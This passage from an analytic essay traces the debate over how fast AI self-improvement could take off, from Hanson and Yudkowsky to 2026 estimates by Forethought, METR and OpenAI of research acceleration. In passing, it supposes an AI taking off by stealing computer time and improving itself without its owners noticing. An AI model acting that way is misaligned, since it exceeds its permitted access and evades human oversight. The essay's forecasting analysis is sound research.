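Hanson had made a broader objection on 4 December, the day before the upload post, in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*. The title refers to the business plans of the dot-com years, in which sales stayed low for a while and then shot upwards. He imagined a company that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all fall into two classes. In the slow class, the company loses most of a million-dollar investment, and in the fast class it soon makes billions. The company concludes that it is a great investment even if the fast class has only a 0.1% chance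 of being right.

Hanson argued that an investor should not accept this, because very few million-dollar investments have ever made billions. Nations and species can also have complicated dynamics, yet few grow a thousandfold or keep accelerating for long. Half of the models in an abstract space may be explosive and still describe almost nothing that happens. The same criticism applies to the table above. Half of its possible exponents may lead to infinity, but that doesn't show how often real processes have such exponents.

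Hanson accepted that explosions can occur. He thought human history was the best evidence for lasting acceleration, but most of that acceleration had come in three sudden jumps, so he expected more jumps rather than a smooth upward curve. He also expected these jumps to be worldwide, unless barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like the barrier between humans and chimpanzees than like those of the farming and industrial eras.

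Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off, but he argued that there could be no universal law against it because Microsoft and Google had taken off. His main answer was again that past trends lacked the feedback loop in question. Hanson replied that ordinary growth contains new feedback loops too. For example, better transport allows a larger and more specialised economy, which can then develop better transport.

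If Yudkowsky was right about the loop, the rarity of past explosions is weaker evidence than Hanson thought, because few past cases resemble an AI redesigning itself. But it doesn't follow that the new loop is explosive. Yudkowsky blamed many of the diminishing returns in human economies on bad incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organisations, none of which should affect a single mind. He asked what fundamental reason there was for returns to diminish. Hanson answered that people make the easiest improvements first. A single mind would do this too, and neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had an estimate of how quickly the remaining improvements would get harder.

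## Later disputes and estimates of the returns to AI research

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years after the debate, Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the question of how quickly the remaining improvements get harder. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls this the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then give it more or better thinking. The question is how much it gets back each time.

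Yudkowsky described three possible answers. A sceptic might argue that returns are logarithmic, because most search spaces are vast and the easy discoveries run out early. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into itself then gets back ln 1,000, or about 6.908 units. Reinvesting those raises the return only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Second, the returns might resemble those of the world economy, and AI would speed up growth gradually, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson. Third, the returns might be so high that an AI could take off by rewriting its own software and buying or stealing time on existing computers.

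Takeoff also depends on how long each round lasts. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, and without them k would have been only 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Yudkowsky compares an AI that has to wait for new chip factories to the slow pile, and one that can improve through software alone to the fast one.

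Yudkowsky proposed using the evolution of human brains, the history of Moore's law and the progress of chess programs, among other things, to estimate the returns. He wanted each side to write down its curves and say which historical observations would refute them. His main example was again that natural selection did not slow down on the way to the human brain. He called his account "incredibly oversimplified", and it concerns the returns to natural selection, which may differ from those to programming. He left the growth curve as an open problem and doubted that anyone could calculate it precisely.

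Hanson was still unconvinced in his 2023 post "AI Risk, Again", where he argued that the FOOM story needs several unlikely things to happen together. For example, one system has to find a way of improving itself that works far better than its rivals' methods, and that method has to keep working over an enormous range without the system's owners noticing.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

By then Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had become the main defender of a gradual takeoff. He debated Yudkowsky in 2021, in an exchange quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. World output doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano predicted that it would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, though he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Like Yudkowsky, he expected runaway growth, but he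 thought that AIs that were only mediocre at improving AI would come first, and that the world would already be changing faster because of them.

Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not work so smoothly, because there is a "very huge gap" between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He said mediocre systems might come only a month before great ones. But as in Fermi's pile, such a small difference in the factor takes many rounds to have a large effect. If a round takes several months, as training a large model can, 100 rounds take decades, and by then the process with the higher factor is only about 22% ahead of the other. Yudkowsky's reply therefore depends on shorter rounds or a larger multiplication factor.

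Yudkowsky also pointed to the jump from chimpanzees to humans, who developed language, mathematics and spaceships in a short time by evolutionary standards. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could bring a large, previously unexploited gain. He argued that AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should find such gains earlier. Yudkowsky accepted that this should change the curve of AI progress somewhat.

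Yudkowsky also conceded that the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero were in a sense more general than an animal at a similar stage of cognitive evolution, despite having much simpler architectures, because they had learned from so much data. In 2008 he had told Hanson that progress would depend on insight and better architecture. Deep learning had instead reached broad abilities by scaling up, before any AI could begin the loop of redesigning itself that he had expected to produce them. Yudkowsky thought that reality had turned out "more extreme" than his own side of the Hanson debate, since the abilities had come so quickly.

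Astral Codex Ten described the talk of criticality as confusing. A nuclear pile loses neutrons, but an AI keeps its improvements, so any AI that can go on improving itself is critical in some sense. A more useful question is whether each improvement takes more or less time than the one before.

### The threshold in returns to research

A standard growth equation makes this question precise:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β).

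Here A is the level of AI software, measured by how much useful thinking it gets out of a given computer, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour speeds up research. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find.

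Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers the computers can run, so L is proportional to A and, in suitable units,

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β).

This is the power law that a fixed group of uploads would follow, with p = 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate rises over time when λ is greater than β, which makes both p and r = λ/β greater than 1. If r is below 1, software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last.

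r is useful because researchers can estimate it before AI does any of the research. If labour grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows at a steady rate r times as high, so r is the number of times software doubles when research input doubles once.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same computer to run two AIs. If the next doubling in efficiency takes six papers, the two AIs need three months and progress slows down. If it takes three, they need six weeks and progress speeds up.

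The pace of improvement depends heavily on r. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the level of software in the model becomes infinite after about 81 days.

Forethought took most of its estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which had compared gains in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in the number of researchers.

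| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems (SAT solvers) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is Forethought's own rough calculation. It divides the median improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought gave more weight to computer vision, then raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 because the data leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training, each of which might double r. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power, while the model holds the amount fixed.

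The final range extends above and below the threshold by the same factor. Its width comes largely from adjustments that nobody has measured. The underlying data also have problems, since a count of researchers does not measure how good they were. In addition, the vision figures measure the computation needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a computer can run depends on the computation needed to run each one.

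### A growing workforce and a fixed stock of computers

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The doublings described by Moore's law stayed regular only because the workforce kept growing. Yudkowsky's research curve R includes this growth without stating it. His upload model can keep the growth because a civilisation of uploads can go on adding researchers, but a single AI project may not be able to.

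But Bloom's finding does not rule out acceleration. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times, which gives a ratio r of about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips. At r = 5, each doubling would take about 15% more research than the one before. But researchers running on those chips would work twice as fast after each doubling, so the doublings would come faster and faster until something else slowed them.

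For chips, that could be factories. For software, the likeliest obstacle is computing power for experiments. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for a turn on the machines. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, investigated how far labour can replace computing power. In a simple version of the problem, the pace of research is

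2 / (1/L + 1/C),

where C is computing power and both inputs start at 1. Ten times as much labour raises the pace to only 1.8, and unlimited labour raises it to 2. Economists call such inputs complements. If labour and computing power are instead good substitutes, there is no such ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu fitted two economic models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing power were highly substitutable in the baseline model, but were complements in the other, which accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models. Which result is right depends on whether useful experiments can stay small while the best AI models grow, and these data do not settle that question.

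Forethought gives several reasons to think that AI researchers can keep making progress without more hardware. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Small experiments can also help predict the results of larger ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before running an experiment, or work on methods such as prompting that need little computing power. Forethought nevertheless admits that researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware, and that these would run out if hardware stayed fixed.

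Training time is a further obstacle, because each round of self-improvement must last at least as long as it takes to train a new model. Forethought answers that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rises thirtyfold, they could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. Rounds could then keep getting shorter, provided that developers keep finding gains large enough to both improve models and shorten training.

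More recent models include these links explicitly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that AI can sustain without any growth in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs. Automating all AI research does not guarantee this, since the feedback may still be too weak. Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said that the most uncertain link was how much improvements in AI speed up the discovery of algorithms. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but called their numerical estimates "very loose". They also avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous. Hanson had complained of much the same confusion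 in 2008.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) revives Fermi's k as a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When this number is above 1, improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. A lab can pass this threshold before any acceleration is visible. It can also progress quickly without passing it, perhaps by buying more computers, so a year of fast progress is not enough to show that the feedback is sustaining itself.

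### What the AI companies measured in 2026

Most of the new data are about tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. The number of experiments per researcher was at its highest since January 2025, though researchers also had much more computing power. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such figures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

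A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and for tasks of four to eight hours, from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. These success rates can't show how much faster research went, because the unfinished tasks may be the ones that everything else has to wait for.

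For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

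If the estimate is right, researchers must be working much faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. She assumes that labour (L) and experimental computing power (C) matter equally, so that the pace of discovery is √(L × C). If C is unchanged, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she estimates that the speed-up needed today is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

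Cotra's formula sets no limit on how far labour can make up for scarce computing power. Under the stricter formula with a ceiling of 2, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve two and a half times as fast. METR's result, if it holds up, is therefore evidence against a bottleneck that tight, although a looser one might still appear as AI labour grows.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew the boldest conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This forecast adds no new measurement of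 the loop. Several of their methods extend recent trends, and the method that models automation uses METR's estimate to choose among its possible futures, so an error in the estimate would carry over into the forecast dates.

### Taking the AI away

The direct equivalent of Yudkowsky's Intel test would be to take AI away from some researchers at a leading lab and measure how much they slow down. No lab has published such an experiment. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a thought experiment instead. Under its definition, AI gives a fourfold speed-up if a company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose all of it and have its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. This definition is clear, but employees still have to guess the size of the speed-up.

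Such guesses can be badly wrong. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers could use AI on only some tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI research in 2026. The programmers' mistaken beliefs are a better reason for caution about the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report.

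A removal experiment would also have to last long enough for people to adapt. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% the following week. OpenAI found that the work researchers shifted to other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers who lost their AI agents would also rearrange their work, so the slowdown in the first week could be much larger than the lasting one.
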